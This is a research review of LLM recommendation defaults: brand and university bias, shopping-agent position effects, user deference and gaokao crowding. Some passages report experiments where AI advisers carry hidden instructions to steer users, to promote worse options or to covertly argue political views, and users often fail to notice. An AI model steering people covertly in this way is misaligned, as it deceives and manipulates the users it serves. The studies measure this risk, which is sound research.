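In March 2025, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026, *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 207 questions on each of ten topics. The questions imitated nine kinds of user, including budget-conscious and environmentally minded ones. For each model and topic, the researchers found the name that appeared most often among the first five recommendations and calculated the share of the 207 answers that included it. Across the ten topics, this share averaged 75.9% for GPT-4o, 71.2% for Gemini and 70.3% for DeepSeek.

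These figures measure how often the favourite appeared anywhere in the top five, not how often it came first. The average also covers very different markets. Samsung appeared in 97% of GPT's smartphone answers, but a handful of companies make most smartphones, so a list of five without Samsung would be strange. Nike's 86% in GPT's answers on running shoes and Stanford's 85% in Gemini's answers on universities are better evidence of a default, because many other names would have been reasonable. GPT's favourite for weekend trips, where the choice is widest, was Portland, which appeared in only 28% of answers.

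Some defaults are guesses about who is asking. The researchers asked their questions in English from Sweden, yet Verizon, an American network, appeared in 88% of Gemini's answers about phone and internet providers. GPT named nearly nine American universities for every European one, although the top ten of the QS world ranking had five European universities and four American ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, leaned less towards the United States on most topics, but it named about 13 American universities for every European one, so the developer's home country can't be the whole explanation.

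Malthouse and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with requests that named only a product. They asked each of six models about each of five products 40 times, which gave 240 lists per product. Individual lists varied, but a core of brands hardly changed. Five brands of cordless drill, among them DeWalt and Bosch, appeared in every drill list. Craftsman and Black+Decker appeared in none of them, and L.L.Bean appeared in no list of hiking jackets.

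Malthouse and colleagues compared the lists with consumer survey data and found that, outside cruises, a brand's prominence had little connection to whether it was listed. For drills and jackets, the models seemed to favour expensive brands over mass-market ones.

Motger, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about apps. They asked ten models for 20 apps that could do a given job, such as streaming music, and repeated each request ten times. They scored the similarity of two lists from 0 to 1, giving more weight to agreement near the top. Lists from the same model scored 0.68 on average, and lists from different models scored 0.43. Among the four commercial models, these averages were higher, at 0.80 and 0.57. Agreement between models was high for streaming music (0.79) and almost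 absent for financial calculators (0.04), where no small group of apps dominates.

The researchers then told the models to rank apps by one criterion at a time, such as price or privacy. For 14 of the 16 criteria, the models' rankings agreed less than they had with no criterion. Agreement stayed about the same only for popularity and user engagement, and Motger and colleagues infer that the models share a default preference for popular apps.

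The inference that the models favour popular apps by default is weaker than it sounds. The researchers didn't compare the recommendations with download figures. If popularity were the default, asking for popular apps should hardly have changed the lists. But the new lists overlapped with the originals by 0.61, close to the average of 0.59 for all criteria, and asking for a good user interface changed them less. The models clearly have something in common, but popularity is only one possibility.

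The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. The best predictor of a brand's prominence in Malthouse and colleagues' lists was how often people search for it on Google. Products that people discuss a lot are often popular, as with music apps, but a premium drill can attract more searches and reviews than a cheap one that more people own. The models may therefore favour what people look up and write about, though this still needs a direct test.

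### Universities

The most detailed test of university advice used much weaker models. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented 360 students by combining 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. For each student, they asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B for three master's programmes with a good chance of admission, and they collected over 25,000 recommendations. Between 52% and 80% of each model's recommendations were for the United States or the United Kingdom, which have about 19% of the universities in the QS ranking that the researchers used as their catalogue. The ranking includes 46 Indian universities, but Llama recommended only one of them and the other two models recommended none.

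The advice also changed with the student's stated wealth. On a scale where 1 is the top of the QS ranking, the average prestige of Mistral's recommendations fell from 0.96 for rich students to 0.57 for poor ones. Llama's fell less, from 0.90 to 0.79. Shailya and colleagues call this digital gatekeeping, since poorer students might have won scholarships to the better universities. Recommending less prestigious universities could also be a clumsy way of saving them money. The data don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers measured a university's accessibility by its distance from the student's country and did not look at fees.

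Shailya and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models may behave differently and that invented profiles leave out most of what matters to a real applicant. However, Rienecker and colleagues found the American tilt in three larger models. It also appeared in older models. In 2024, Ranjan and Gupta, in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, asked three of them to invent staff for Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard came up far more often than in LinkedIn data. Their measure is rough because it counted a person with two such degrees twice, which let ChatGPT's rate reach 117%.

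Newer models have had less testing on education. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which six models, including GPT-5.2, acted as school counsellors and gave 243,000 multiple-choice answers. The researchers repeated part of the test five times with DeepSeek Chat, and the answers correlated at 0.89 between runs. A student who asks that model the same question twice will usually get similar advice.

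### Letting the assistant shop

A shopping agent is an assistant that visits an online shop and buys something for the user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to test how such agents choose when given no priorities. They told the agents that the customer had no particular requirements and asked for "what would work well for a typical person". Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and varying prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels.

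Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all preferred lower prices and better reviews, but to very different degrees. With the same eight fitness watches on offer, Claude bought one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while the other two each bought it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold.

Position had a large effect, even though it is unrelated to quality. GPT-4.1 was nearly nine times as likely to buy a product in the top left corner as an identical one in the bottom right, based on the published weights. Claude preferred the middle columns and Gemini the right-hand side. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias. It also remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, so the screen layout wasn't the cause.

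The same experiments provide the clearest evidence that a default can change without notice. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted substantially between products even though no seller had changed anything, and the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row.

### Where the weightings come from

Training as a whole clearly produces defaults. Malthouse and colleagues gave the models no web access and no information about the user, so the preference for DeWalt must have come from what the models had learned. Which part of training is responsible can only be inferred. The most common explanation is that models favour names that appear often, or in positive contexts, in their training text. The link with Google searches fits this explanation, but searches also reflect how much people like a brand. L.L.Bean appeared in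 88% of lists once the request borrowed language from the company's own marketing, so models can leave out brands they have learned about. A proper test would train two models on texts that differ only in how often they mention a brand, and none of these studies did that.

Human ratings are another plausible source of these preferences. Developers typically train a model further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If raters prefer answers that name a familiar brand or a famous university, the model will learn to name them. Rienecker and colleagues suggest that users' reactions could have a similar effect, but they didn't test this.

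Instructions have a well-established effect on what assistants favour. Allouah and colleagues made agents more sensitive to price by telling them that the customer was price-sensitive, and in the hotel experiments, adding a sentence or two about the user changed every estimate. A developer can do the same with standing instructions that the user never sees. It is unclear how much consumer apps do this, because most audits use a programming interface (API) that bypasses the app. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared health advice from apps and APIs and found systematic differences. The weights that an audit estimates may therefore differ from those that apply when someone uses ChatGPT on a phone.

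The pages an assistant finds when it searches the web could also change its answer. Motger and colleagues found that web search added no new criteria to those the commercial models said they used, and made their lists only slightly less consistent. They did not check whether it changed which apps the models recommended. The hotel experiments show that a model's trade-offs depend on how the text it reads describes each option, so a retrieved page could plausibly change them too.

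A seller can pay a shop for a better position or a "sponsored" label on the page an assistant reads. Allouah and colleagues showed that the "sponsored" label made their agents less likely to buy a product, while an "overall pick" label made them more likely to. An assistant's developer could also sell influence over its recommendations. That would change the default directly, and tests through an API might miss it if the paid recommendations appeared only in the consumer app.

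### How an assistant differs from a published ranking

Unlike a ranking, an assistant often gives different people different lists, which should weaken its effect on demand. When requests described a shopper's needs and budget, Craftsman went from appearing in none of the drill lists to 35% of them, although L.L.Bean reached only 5% of jacket lists. An assistant that remembers its users could go further and apply different weights for each person. But personalising from a label such as "student" can replace one default with several. If every student gets the cheapest room and every business traveller the most expensive, the advice still doesn't reflect the differences among students.

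Disagreement between assistants should also weaken the effect, as it seems to have done with business school rankings. This helps less if most people use the same assistant, or if the leading models agree, as they largely do on music apps.

Law schools could reorganise around weights that stayed fairly stable for three decades, but a college that spent five years adapting to one model's preferences might find that the next version had different ones. Frequent updates therefore make entrenchment less likely, but they cause sudden swings in demand. They also don't protect against a preference that most models share, and models from five different companies favoured American universities.

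When the weights an assistant gives to different factors are hidden, institutions can't optimize for them as precisely as law schools did for the U.S. News formula, but it is also harder for critics to challenge them. A college that suspects an assistant of undervaluing low fees has to run an experiment before it can complain.

Assistants could have a stronger effect than rankings because their lists are shorter. Colleges just past the first page of the U.S. News guide lost a few applications, but they were still in the guide. An assistant that suggests five brands leaves out all the others, and a shopping agent buys only one product.

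Assistants also cover far more choices than published rankings do. U.S. News ranks colleges and hospitals, but most everyday decisions have never had a dominant national list. No magazine ranks the family doctors within 20 minutes of a patient's home, whereas an assistant will pick one for anyone who asks.

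## Whether people follow the advice, and how alike their choices become

When an AI assistant picks a family doctor for someone, its answer has no effect until someone acts on it. A patient might read its list of doctors and then ring the one her neighbour likes, think over its top suggestion and accept it, or tell it to book whoever seems best and learn the doctor's name from the confirmation. The same default weighting could produce the answer in all three cases, but it may barely affect the choice of a patient who only reads the list, while fully determining the choice of one who delegates.

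In the two-college example, f was the fraction of students who follow a recommendation regardless of their own preference, and an f of just over one sixth reversed the majority. Everyone who delegates the choice counts towards f, but people who read a list or hear a recommendation count only if it overrides their own preference.

Behavioural scientists have long studied a related kind of default, which is what people get if they do nothing. For example, a pension plan may enrol new staff unless they opt out. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). A standard deviation measures how widely results spread, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The effects varied a lot, and in two of the studies the default made people less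 likely to choose the default option. The average may also be too high, because positive results are more likely to be published. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a larger collection of experiments on nudges of all kinds, the average effect almost vanished. That is a reason to distrust the 0.68, though it doesn't show that defaults in particular fail.

These findings apply most directly to delegation, where the assistant's pick goes ahead unless the user objects. Someone who only hears a recommendation still has to apply, book or buy, so inertia doesn't make them more likely to follow it. But defaults also worked better when people read them as a sign of what the designer thought they should do, and people can read a recommendation the same way.

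### Accepting a recommendation

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave 50 professional data analysts an AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, and asked them to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or stop an advisory programme. To do so, the analysts had to make four choices with no right answer. One was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). That is close to a choice of weighting, since it determines what counts as a good farm.

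In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip determined which side the agent would favour for each choice, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This is what would happen if the agent settled 72% of the choices and the analysts split evenly on the rest, so f is about 0.72. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent was assigned the opposite one.

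The agent also favoured either expanding or stopping the programme, again at random, but this had much less direct effect. It moved the final recommendation by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). Yet the agent's leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an assistant can influence a decision by how it sets up the comparison, even if people resist its advice on the decision itself. For example, a student who would resent being told to go to college A may accept a suggestion to compare two colleges on graduate pay.

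The trial was small, and Anthropic was studying its own product. Cornelißen also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, although this is very unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points. A bigger problem with applying the result to college choices is that the analysts had no stake in the farms, whereas a student has to live with the choice for years.

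People also had some reason to defer to the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or coding, compared with 6% of those done with it. People who find an assistant reliable on technical questions may keep trusting it on questions of priority, where it has no special claim to be right.

*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate options before and after consulting an AI adviser. The decisions included financial ones, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and emotional ones, such as dealing with criticism at work. Each had four options, one designed to be the best, and some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse one. These advisers shifted preferences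 towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called the advisers helpful.

Both experiments used advisers instructed to argue for something. An assistant with an ordinary default isn't trying to persuade anyone, and a plain list of five drills contains no argument for any of them, so 86% and 38 points are probably too high for everyday advice. But people evidently can't be relied on to notice when advice doesn't suit them, so satisfaction ratings are weak evidence of whether an assistant's default fits its users.

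### Persuasion in passing

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers told models to argue for a position on British political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If advice on colleges works the same way, discussing an option with an assistant will influence people more than seeing it on a list.

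In other experiments, described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI can beat skilled human persuaders. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, not just on what people say. In experiments like these, however, the researchers decide that a persuasive conversation will take place.

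Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot changes people's views when it can argue only if a topic comes up naturally. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever it came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

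Recommendations could have a larger effect than the one-point result. People bring up colleges or running shoes themselves, often because they haven't made up their minds. In that respect asking for advice resembles the open conversation, although an assistant comparing two colleges isn't usually trying to win an argument. A recommendation can also change what someone does without changing their opinions. A man who lets an agent order him a drill may end up with a DeWalt without ever forming a view on whether expensive drills are worth the money.

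The result does count against the idea that assistants gradually change what people value through incidental remarks. Eight weeks of deliberate argument hardly moved opinion on one policy, so an unintended lean towards prestige or salary, scattered through conversations about other things, would presumably do less. But eight weeks is short compared with growing up with an assistant, and a teenager's ideas about a good career may be less settled than an adult's view of a policy.

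### Letting the agent choose

Matz and colleagues tested delegation directly in two studies. The first used 110,000 choices by 1,000 American Facebook users, in data from 2007 to 2012. Each choice was a page that the user had followed, such as a singer's or a newspaper's. The researchers set aside ten of each user's 110 pages as background information and arranged the other 100 into 50 pairs. GPT-4o then picked one page from each pair, acting either as a generic agent that knew nothing about the user or as a personalised agent that was given the user's age, gender, ten background pages and a 20-line summary of their status updates.

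The researchers measured distinctiveness by how few people followed the chosen pages. In their data, Eminem's page had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf's had 69, so pages like Piaf's would count as far more distinctive. As a baseline, they picked one page from each pair at random. The user followed both pages, so either pick reflected a real taste, and random picks preserve the user's usual mix of famous and obscure pages. Compared with this baseline, the generic agent lowered distinctiveness by d = 0.21 and the personalised agent by d = 0.08.

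These effects are small, partly because the agents could only choose among things the user already liked. The study compared the agents' choices with a random draw, but a person asked to pick a favourite from each pair might also have leaned towards the famous page. The study therefore shows that the agents favoured popular pages, but not that they did so more than the users would have.

Personalisation had a cost. Matz and colleagues scored how evenly each person's pages were spread across topics such as music and sport, using normalised entropy:

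entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all topics) / log k

Here p is the share of pages on a topic and k is the number of topics. The score is 0 if every page is on one topic and 1 if the pages are spread evenly. Someone whose pages divide equally between two of four topics scores 0.5. The personalised agent lowered this score by d = 0.31 and the generic agent by 0.21, so the agent that kept people more distinct from each other also narrowed each person's range more.

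The second study had a better comparison, because 348 people made the same kind of choices as the agents. Each person browsed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 of each, for a total of 12,097 choices. Some people saw the catalogue in random order. For others, a model ordered it either for a general audience or for them personally, based on their ChatGPT history. The order had little effect, and the only significant difference was a small one in distinctiveness between the random and personalised orders.

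Agents then made their own picks from the same catalogue. The table shows how far these picks differ from random ones, which score 0, in standard deviations. Lower distinctiveness means the agents picked more popular items, and lower topical variety means they picked from a narrower range of topics.

| Who chose | Distinctiveness | Topical variety |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.63 | −0.36 |
| Generic agent | −2.05 | −0.10 |
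| Agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history | −0.15 | −0.37 |
| Agent that saw the person's picks, choosing all at once | −0.76 | −0.39 |
| Agent that saw the person's picks, choosing one at a time | −0.31 | −1.72 |

People tended to choose popular titles even without help, but the generic agent did so much more. Its choices were less distinctive than people's own (d = 2.20), while the agent with the ChatGPT summary made more distinctive choices than people did (d = 0.74).

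Sorting and delegation both involved a model. People still chose much the same things as they would have otherwise when the model only arranged the options, but their choices lost most of their distinctiveness when it made the final pick without knowing anything about them. A default weighting may therefore do little harm in a well-stocked catalogue that people browse for themselves, but a lot in an agent that buys on their behalf.

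The comparison is imperfect, partly because GPT-5.2 did the sorting and the smaller GPT-5-mini did the choosing. Each person also had to pick at least ten items and could see all 150, which gave them good reason to look past the top of the page. An experiment with 348 people could easily miss an effect as small as that of the page break in the U.S. News guide. Matz and colleagues also did not test advice that falls between sorting and choosing, as much everyday advice does. For example, an assistant that suggests five colleges leaves the user to choose but has already dropped the rest.

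The personalised agent's picks were nearly as obscure as random ones, and popularity figures can't show whether people would have enjoyed them. The picks differed from user to user, but not in the ways the users' own choices had differed before. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual picks. An agent that saw someone's actual picks preserved those original differences better, particularly when it chose everything at once. When it chose one item at a time and treated each of its own picks as more evidence of the person's taste, the range of topics collapsed. A shopping or streaming agent that learns as it goes could work in much the same way.

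### Students who ask about universities

Some of the most detailed figures outside China come from *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026), a survey of 5,095 American high-school students by EAB, a company that sells recruitment services to colleges. In October and November 2025, 46% of students used AI tools to gather information about colleges, up from 26% that spring. Of those who used AI in their search, 62% used it to find colleges that would suit them and 48% to discover unfamiliar ones. The sample was 72% female, so the exact percentages may not hold for students in general.

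EAB's *More than Half of Parents Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026) reports that 57% of more than 2,500 parents had used AI to evaluate colleges for their children.

Students can use AI tools without being influenced by them, and the student survey gives mixed evidence of how much influence the tools have. Only 7% of students named AI tools among their one or two most trusted sources. When asked for up to two places they went first to look into a particular college, 40% named websites such as the college's own, 26% a search engine, and 7% an AI tool. Yet 34% said that AI research had increased their interest in a college, and 18% had removed one from their list because of it. EAB does not make clear whether that is 18% of all students or only of those who used AI in their search. If the latter, it is about 8% of all students.

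Self-reports like these can overstate or understate an assistant's influence. A student who drops a college after an assistant mentions its fees might have dropped it later anyway, when she saw the fees on the college's website. Students may also be influenced without noticing. In the analysts' trial, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

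The students' written answers give some idea of how often people leave their priorities unstated, though EAB published only a selection. One student asked just for a list of colleges that were good for their major. Another told the assistant that they wanted to stay in the state, spend little, concentrate on studying and live at home, and reported that it "confirmed that [school] is the right fit". The assistant's default priorities can have a large effect on its answer to the first request but very little on its answer to the second, because the second student stated their own priorities.

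*How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) reports research finding that AI had influenced nearly a quarter of international school students' decisions about university. This influence could range from helping a student check an entry requirement to leading them to choose a different country, and only some of it would depend on how the assistant weighs one university against another.

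In October 2026 OpenAI also added a college planner to ChatGPT for Teens to help students track application deadlines, financial aid steps, scholarships and fee waivers, according to *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens to track applications* (Revell, 2026). None of those tasks requires the assistant to rank colleges, and a reminder about a fee waiver might let a student apply to more of them. But a student who already manages her applications in ChatGPT may naturally ask it which college to add.

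### What the assistant replaces

Even strong influence doesn't always make choices more alike. In the two-college example, 400 of the 1,000 students would pick college A on their own and 600 would pick B, so two students drawn at random would choose the same college about 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). If a fifth of the students follow a recommendation of A, 120 of them switch from B and the split becomes 520 to 480. The chance of a match then falls to about 50%, so the group is slightly more varied. If 72% follow the recommendation, as the analysts in effect did, A gets 832 students and the chance of a match rises to 72%.

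How varied students' choices are also depends on what the assistant replaces. Most students consult sources of their own, such as a parent or a teacher, as well as published rankings. If an assistant replaced those personal sources, and not just the rankings, students' choices could become more alike.

There are signs of such a shift, but AI may not be the cause. The share of students who consulted their parents about colleges fell from 73% in 2021 to 66% in 2025, which EAB attributes to parents' unusual involvement during the pandemic. Students can also use an assistant without giving up other sources. About a third of students in the survey said that AI had led them to a college they hadn't considered, and 34% of the parents said the same. This would make choices more varied if the new colleges were small local ones and less varied if everyone discovered the same famous ones, but EAB's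 figures don't show which happened.

Many students would otherwise use a search engine to look for colleges. According to *How Online Algorithms Rig the College Search Process* (Powers, 2026), search engines steer students with fewer resources towards colleges with worse outcomes, many of them predatory for-profit ones. An assistant that recommended the same few solid public universities to all those students would make their choices more alike and might well leave them better off. But an assistant might instead repeat the search engines' pattern, as the small models that Shailya and colleagues tested did when they recommended less prestigious universities to poorer students.

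Searching is also becoming more like asking an assistant, because Google now puts AI-written answers above its results. EAB (2026), in marketing material for its services, estimates that roughly 60% of Google searches in the United States end without a visit to another website. A student who avoids ChatGPT and googles "good colleges for nursing" may still get a model's default weighting without meaning to.

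A direct test would give an assistant to a random half of the students in a group of schools, leave the rest to their usual sources, and compare how widely the two halves spread their applications. It would need schools with few counsellors and schools with many, because the same assistant could widen students' options in one kind of school and narrow them in the other.

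## When many applicants get the same advice about limited places

When an assistant recommends something scarce, such as a degree course with 50 places, the value of its advice to each person depends on how many others get the same advice and act on it. Film recommendations don't have this problem, because a million people can watch the same film. A course recommendation that would be right for any one applicant can be bad for applicants as a group if too many of them follow it.

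### A thousand applicants and 20 programmes

Suppose 1,000 applicants with similar scores are choosing among 20 comparable programmes with 50 places each. If their first choices spread evenly, 50 people choose each programme and everyone gets in. But if they all follow advice from the same assistant, and it recommends the same five programmes to everyone, they compete for 250 places. Then 750 applicants miss their first choice, while the 750 places at the other 15 programmes are nobody's first choice.

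The assistant may be right that the five programmes are slightly better than the rest. If only one applicant follows the advice and the others stay evenly spread, she becomes the 51st applicant for 50 places and has a 98% chance of getting in. If all 1,000 follow it, each of the five programmes has 200 applicants for 50 places, and her chance falls to 25%. She would then do better to ignore the advice, because any of the other 15 programmes would certainly take her.

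People who never consulted the assistant can lose places too. Suppose 200 applicants follow the advice and the other 800 spread themselves evenly over all 20 programmes. Each of the five recommended programmes then gets 80 applicants for its 50 places, 40 of whom followed the advice, so 150 people miss out across the five. If a lottery decides who gets in, about 75 of them will be people who chose for themselves.

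The problem disappears if different assistants' recommendations spread applicants evenly across programmes. Four assistants with 250 users each could recommend four different sets of five programmes, and every programme would get 50 applicants. A single assistant could get the same result by deliberately varying its answers.

### How Chinese applicants get their places

The largest real case is China, where nearly all applicants for ordinary degree courses compete on one exam, the gaokao, held each June. Candidates get a score and a rank within their province. Universities set aside places for each province, so students in Zhejiang compete for those places only with each other. Once the scores are out, candidates have a few days to submit a ranked list of programmes, or of small groups of programmes at one university.

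The admissions system takes candidates in order of score and gives each one the highest choice on their list that still has room. The score of the last person admitted to a programme becomes its cut-off, so the cut-off depends on who applied that year and isn't set in advance.

AI tools work backwards from these records. *1290万考生，命运交给AI的第一个夏天* (版君, 2026), a commentary on the new services, describes how the applicant enters a province, exam subjects, score and rank, and the tool returns programmes sorted into reach, match and safe, along with admission trends and job prospects.

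A tool that relies on last year's cut-off can mislead applicants. In 2025, Wenzhou University's artificial intelligence degree admitted Zhejiang applicants down to rank 69,095, according to *人工智能专业分数“杀疯了” 有学校位次提升近万名* (张, 2026). An applicant ranked 65,000th in 2026 would have been about 4,000 places inside that line, so the tool would probably have called the degree a match. But the 2026 cut-off was rank 60,907, so she would have missed it by about 4,000 places.

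Applicants who miss one choice can still get a place at another lower on their list. Lists in many provinces now run to dozens of choices, according to Nanfang+'s *让AI帮填高考志愿火了！* (2026). If all 1,000 applicants in the example list all 20 programmes in the same order, they all get a place. The programmes are comparable, so most people lose little by getting their twelfth choice. But if they all list the same ten programmes, 500 people get no place and 500 places stay empty.

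With a fixed number of applicants and places, cut-offs can't rise everywhere, because each crowded programme leaves room at another. Applicants lose out when their lists don't include the programmes with room. A long list gives little protection if the same tool gave everyone of similar rank the same programmes, including the supposedly safe choices at the bottom.

A longer list also doesn't help a candidate who gets into a group of programmes but may find that the subjects she wanted are full. If she has refused to accept another subject, the university can reject her, and she can't go back to the next choice on her list in that round. She then has to pick from whatever places remain. 杨, 张 and colleagues (2026) report in *2026湖南高招投档数据释放哪些信号* that 371 programme groups in Hunan were short of qualified applicants after the first round in 2026. Many were at private colleges or in joint programmes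 with foreign universities, which tend to be expensive.

### How many people use the tools

China's Ministry of Education put registrations for the 2026 exam at 12.9 million, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). The most quoted figures on AI use come from iiMedia Research, a commercial data company. It expected more than 92 million people to use AI application tools in 2026. It also reported that 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draft a list, and that more than 60% of parents treated AI recommendations as a key reference. Zhang (2026) gives these figures in *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* but doesn't explain how iiMedia arrived at them.

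Ninety-two million users would be about seven for every candidate. This is possible because parents, relatives, teachers and younger students also use the tools, and someone who tries three apps may appear in three companies' counts. The 78.4% figure is more useful here and would mean about 10 million candidates, though some may only have looked up a single fact.

The companies' own counts also don't show how many candidates submitted a list that an assistant had written. Alibaba said that 14 million people had asked its assistant, Qwen, about the gaokao by 24 June, which was more than the number of candidates. By 8 July the figure was over 40 million, and Qwen had issued 23 million free application reports, according to *AI填志愿成新趋势* (2026), a news item from NetEase. Baidu claimed about 250 million users for all its exam services but only 15 million for its application assistant, according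 to 钛媒体's *百度发布高考数据* (2026).

Families who pay for human advice may not be getting an independent opinion either. Qwen's product manager told Nanfang+ that fewer than 5% of families hire a consultant. Guancha's *高考志愿咨询师九成用AI，其中六成是千问* (2026) describes a survey in which more than 90% of consultants used AI in their work, and six in ten of those mentioned Qwen. The survey came from an exam information platform that Guancha doesn't name, so the percentages deserve little weight. However, Chinese state television exposed consulting firms that charged 4,980 to 12,980 yuan (roughly $700 to $1,800) for plans that came from free AI models.

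### The warnings about crowding

Xu Qicheng, a senior teacher in Anhui province who has advised applicants for years, warned in China National Radio's *AI“一键生成”最优高考志愿？* (2026) that everyone uses the same few programs. Students with the same score therefore get basically the same advice, crowd into the same choices and are more likely to miss out. Xu added that the tools' data go out of date as universities change their intake and unfashionable subjects become popular. The two problems make each other worse, because last year's cut-offs don't reflect the crowding that the tools help cause this year.

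The Beijing News's *高考志愿填报莫过度迷信AI* (2026) calls the effect "algorithm resonance" and warns that it could raise cut-offs and make safe choices risky. 新湖南's *扎堆用AI填志愿会造成报考撞车吗* (2026) says that the main free tools use very similar data and logic, and that the popular universities and subjects they suggest overlap heavily. It refers to a trial of the tools but doesn't give the overlap figure that would have settled the point. Chinese education experts also warned of a surge in similar applications in CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026).

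These warnings are plausible, but they may not be independent. The Beijing News and Nanfang+ both describe the danger in almost the same words Xu used a few days earlier. The Beijing News also advises readers to compare several tools because their algorithms and data differ, which is hard to reconcile with its warning that they all give the same answer. One parent who had paid for several services told China National Radio that they produced different plans. That is only one family's experience, but such differences would spread applicants out.

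Developers say the newer tools avoid the problem by asking about more than scores. According to Qwen's product manager, two candidates with identical scores, subjects and provinces get completely different answers if their needs and preferences differ. The tool is supposed to pick up on it when a candidate mentions, for example, not wanting to live far from home. Chen Hao, who works on AI at Xidian University, told Nanfang+ that such personalisation can avoid some of the crowding seen in the past.

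The claim holds only if its condition is met. If two candidates enter only a score and a rank, the tool has nothing else to tell them apart, and many 18-year-olds have little to add. Guancha quotes Tang Jiangpeng, an education researcher in Shenzhen, as saying that many students don't ask themselves what they want to do until after the exam, or even after the results. Candidates who do state preferences may also want similar things. In iiMedia's 2026 report on university applications, 39.8% of candidates preferred universities in the largest and fastest-growing cities. A tool that followed those preferences would still send many people to the same places.

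Researchers could test how much the lists overlap by giving several tools the same profile and giving one tool many slightly different profiles. This would be cheap, since most of the tools are free.

### What the 2026 cut-offs show

Cut-offs rose sharply for some subjects in 2026, especially for degrees in artificial intelligence. 张 compared two years of admissions in Zhejiang. The table shows the lowest rank admitted, and a smaller number means tougher competition.

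| AI degree at | Places in 2025 | Places in 2026 | Lowest rank in 2025 | Lowest rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongji University | 5 | 6 | 2,960 | 2,620 |
| Hangzhou Dianzi University | 116 | 120 | 22,178 | 20,656 |
| Wenzhou University | 53 | 53 | 69,095 | 60,907 |
| Zhejiang University of Water Resources and Electric Power | 41 | 52 | 106,907 | 98,394 |
| Zhejiang Shuren University | 100 | 99 | 172,332 | 162,430 |

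Competition increased at every level, even where universities had added places. This would happen if assistants were recommending AI degrees to everybody, but it would also happen if everybody had noticed the AI boom, which is how 张 explains it.

National coverage gives similar reasons. In *2026年高考投档线释放哪些信号*, 吴 and 杨 (2026) found higher cut-offs at several universities for AI, chip design and electrical engineering, and linked them to job prospects and the government's new five-year plan. The state electricity company, for example, had announced 4 trillion yuan of investment over five years, 40% more than in the previous five. The earlier rush into computing happened without chatbots, and Chen Zhiwen, an education researcher, told 吴 and 杨 that the enthusiasm for AI degrees follows the same logic.

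The empty places in Hunan's 371 undersubscribed groups were mostly in programmes that applicants had ordinary reasons to avoid, unlike those in the 20-programme example, where the neglected programmes are assumed to be just as good as the rest. 杨 and colleagues describe families weighing fees and job prospects more carefully, and the province had added nearly 10,000 places for science applicants that year.

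This coverage doesn't show whether AI advice caused crowding in 2026. An assistant could have strengthened an existing fashion, and a cut-off can't show why people applied. Comparing 2026 with 2025 wouldn't isolate the effect of AI advice, because Baidu's application assistant already had more than 10 million users on a single day in June 2025, according to media reports cited by Xinhua.

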